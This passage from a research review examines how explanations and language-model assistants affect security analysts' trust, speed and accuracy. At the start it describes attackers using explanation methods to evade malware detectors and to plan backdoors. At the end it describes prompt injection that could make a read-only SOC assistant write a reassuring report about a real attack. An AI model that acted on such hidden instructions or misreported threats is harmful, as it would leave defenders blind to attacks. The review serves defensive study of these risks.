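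An attacker could use the explanation to decide what to change, since malware can often choose its own source port. The review describes attacks of this kind. Demetrio and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find a few bytes in a program's header that they could change to evade a detector. Severi and colleagues used SHAP to choose the features for a backdoor, which made the attack up to three times as successful as a simpler method without explanations.

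If a supplier builds one detailed display for both designers and analysts, anyone with an analyst's login can see which features matter, including an attacker who buys the product or steals an account. Limiting the detailed display to the supplier's own team reduces that risk, but it helps less against an attacker who can query the model freely, because they can run SHAP using only queries.

### What analysts ask for

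A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's networks and computers for attacks. Many SOCs have three tiers of staff. Tier 1 sorts incoming alerts (triage), Tier 2 investigates the serious ones, and Tier 3 searches for hidden attackers and examines complex cases.

Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people and then interviewed 24 SOC professionals (nine from Tier 1, eleven from Tier 2 and four from Tier 3). Participants had one to seven years of experience. The researchers recruited them through professional forums and contacts, and showed them mock-up dashboards with confidence scores, attributions and attack timelines.

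The survey data may be less reliable than the sample size suggests. *Survey Perspective*, an earlier paper by the same team, describes what appears to be the same survey with 236 responses, some of them generated with AI. Three researchers sorted the responses and kept only those they judged to be human, but the paper doesn't give how many remained. The later paper's account of its methods doesn't mention such a check.

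In the interviews, analysts mostly wanted a short summary, known signs of an attack and a recommended next step. They also wanted context from their own organisation. One manager said that a confidence score would mean more with an explanation of how the system reached it. Several wanted the system to connect related alerts, because an attack usually sets off more than one. Needs differed by tier, and Tier 3 staff were the most interested in the model's internals.

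Much of this information doesn't explain the model. "Isolate this computer", for example, may be excellent advice without showing why the model raised the alert. Analysts could therefore be very satisfied with a dashboard that would never help them notice a backdoor in the model.

The survey and the interviews also differ on attributions. Survey respondents were interested in seeing how much each feature contributed, but interviewees rarely mentioned using charts of these contributions during live work. An explanation that sounds useful in a questionnaire can still be too slow for triage. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of research on sorting alerts, also identifies slower investigations as a persistent barrier, along with poor integration with existing tools and formats that don't match the concepts analysts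 work with.

### Did decisions improve, or only confidence?

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. Their published data don't show the fall. The paper's appendix gives 20 trust scores out of 10 from ten analysts, sorted by the complexity of the explanation:

| Complexity | Number of scores | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
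| Low | 4 | 4–5 | 4.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 6–7 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8–9 | 8.3 |

In these figures, more complex explanations always have higher trust scores. The appendix omits some of the data, so the curve's decline may appear in the rest. But the researchers derived the scores from interview comments, and some of the comments they filed under "high" complexity only praise clear next steps. Too much detail may plausibly overwhelm analysts, as several interviewees described, but the curve is better read as an illustration of that idea than as a measurement of it.

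The paper also reports a small pilot in which analysts sorted ten alerts with either basic explanations or CORTEX, the team's design for explanations that expand according to the reader's role. With CORTEX, the average time per alert fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and a standard measure of mental workload fell by 18%. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64% for basic explanations.

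None of these figures measures whether analysts made more correct decisions. The model's confidence is a poor substitute for its accuracy, especially under attack. If a backdoored detector is 99% sure that a malicious app is harmless, an analyst who trusts it completely gets a perfect score on this measure and lets the malware through. The paper also doesn't give the number of participants. The study is good evidence about preferences and some evidence about speed, but it can't show that explanations improved security.

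Two other studies did look at accuracy, with different results. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nyre-Yu and colleagues on an explanation tool that an organisation had deployed. Analysts made little use of the tool, and it did not make them more accurate. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports that the style of an explanation affected accuracy, workload and the calibration of trust. It recommends explanations that experienced analysts can manipulate, such as counterfactuals. Counterfactuals brought no benefit in Haag's pooled results, which therefore give little support to that choice, but few participants in those studies were doing work like an analyst's.

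### Language-model assistants in daily use

Field researchers can observe what analysts do as well as what they say. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe 14 months in a university's SOC, where two doctoral students worked as Tier 1 analysts. They built a language-model assistant that investigates alerts by itself. It looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the computer that contacted them and who uses it, and drafts a report in the format analysts already used. It can read from the SOC's systems but can't change anything in them.

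A small group of experienced analysts had access to the assistant for real alerts during the last four months. In more than 90% of cases, they reused its output in the final report. The researchers think this was mainly because analysts could easily verify the output. It came with screenshots of the web pages the assistant consulted, captured by a separate browser program, so analysts could compare the model's text with evidence the model didn't write. By contrast, analysts usually have no independent way to check an attribution.

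The 90% figure measures whether analysts used the assistant's reports, not whether the reports were correct. Because most alerts in a SOC are harmless, an assistant could miss every real attack and analysts could still reuse nearly all of its reports. The estimated time saving of 30–50% for the heaviest users is also uncertain because it relies on analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand.

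Banstola and colleagues also found that analysts who did more to adapt the assistant's instructions were more comfortable trusting it. Adapting the instructions may have built their trust, or analysts who already trusted the assistant may have been more willing to spend time on it. Distinguishing these explanations would require a controlled experiment, which the researchers say was not feasible in a working SOC.

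The study by Hahn and colleagues has a similar limitation. Two doctoral students spent six months with the security team of a multinational company and built several tools with its staff. Their first tool for writing database searches did badly because it relied on a supplier's generic examples and sometimes produced made-up values. Analysts used it more after the researchers added a separate field for log data and examples from the analysts' own work. But the SOC's director had also told analysts to contribute those examples, so the improvements may not fully explain the increase.

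Security analysts seem to use language models mostly to interpret information rather than to make decisions. Singh, Tariq and colleagues studied 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months and found that the analysts mainly wanted help interpreting commands and technical data. An experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents suggests that this caution is sensible. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, but when analysts worked with the model, the summaries could become more readable and consistent with less effort.

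### Where practitioners and experiments agree

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Each participant drew an ideal workflow that included a language model and then argued against it. They also rated five risks, and almost all rated over-reliance highest. They mainly feared that someone would accept a wrong answer and miss a real attack.

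Interviews like these are a good way to learn about workloads, needs and habits that metrics don't record. They can also expose gaps between advice and practice. Nearly all participants recommended letting the model retrieve relevant documents before it answers, but only one mentioned using this technique. Interviews can't establish whether an explanation was true, because people can't report errors they never noticed. To check that, researchers need independent knowledge of what the model computed, as in the tests with planted flaws. The participants were also volunteers with experience of language models, and some may have overstated how carefully they check the output.

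Their accounts of habit fit the laboratory results well. One manager predicted that staff would see the model work, skip a review because that was easier, and then keep skipping it. The students tested by Jones and colleagues likewise relied more on an assistant that had been right before, although their reliance grew within minutes, while the manager was describing a gradual change in working habits.

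Practitioners disagreed about whether explanations would help. Many wanted reasoning and sources so that they could verify an answer and avoid blind trust. Others warned that a model can argue persuasively when it is wrong and that its citations are not always reliable. The experiments by Danry and colleagues support the warning about persuasive reasoning, since deceptive explanations made false headlines more believable. They are less relevant to sources, because participants in such experiments usually had only the explanation, while an analyst can check the log. Analysts may therefore benefit more from explanations than those experiments suggest, if they have time to check.

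Thurner and colleagues report that practitioners expected less experienced analysts to trust the model too readily. Some said only experts could reliably spot its errors, but others considered it most useful to juniors. In the experiments by Danry and colleagues, self-rated knowledge did not protect participants from being misled. This is only weak evidence against the practitioners' view, because believing that one knows about a headline is very different from having spent years reading network logs.

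Laboratory studies also tend to leave out accountability. Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, found that the prospect of scrutiny affected whether professionals overrode an AI system. An analyst might therefore accept a doubtful verdict because it is easier to defend later, and a researcher who counted only acceptances would mistake this for trust. Singh and Mulgund also found that explanations shifted attention from the original signal to the explanation, and moved mental effort around instead of removing it.

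That shift matters if an attacker can influence the explanation. Thurner and colleagues had left attacks on language models off their list of risks, but participants kept raising them. One was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. A SOC assistant reads emails and logs that may contain such text. Banstola and colleagues gave their assistant read-only access, which prevents it from changing the SOC's systems but would not stop it, if manipulated, from writing a reassuring report about a real attack.
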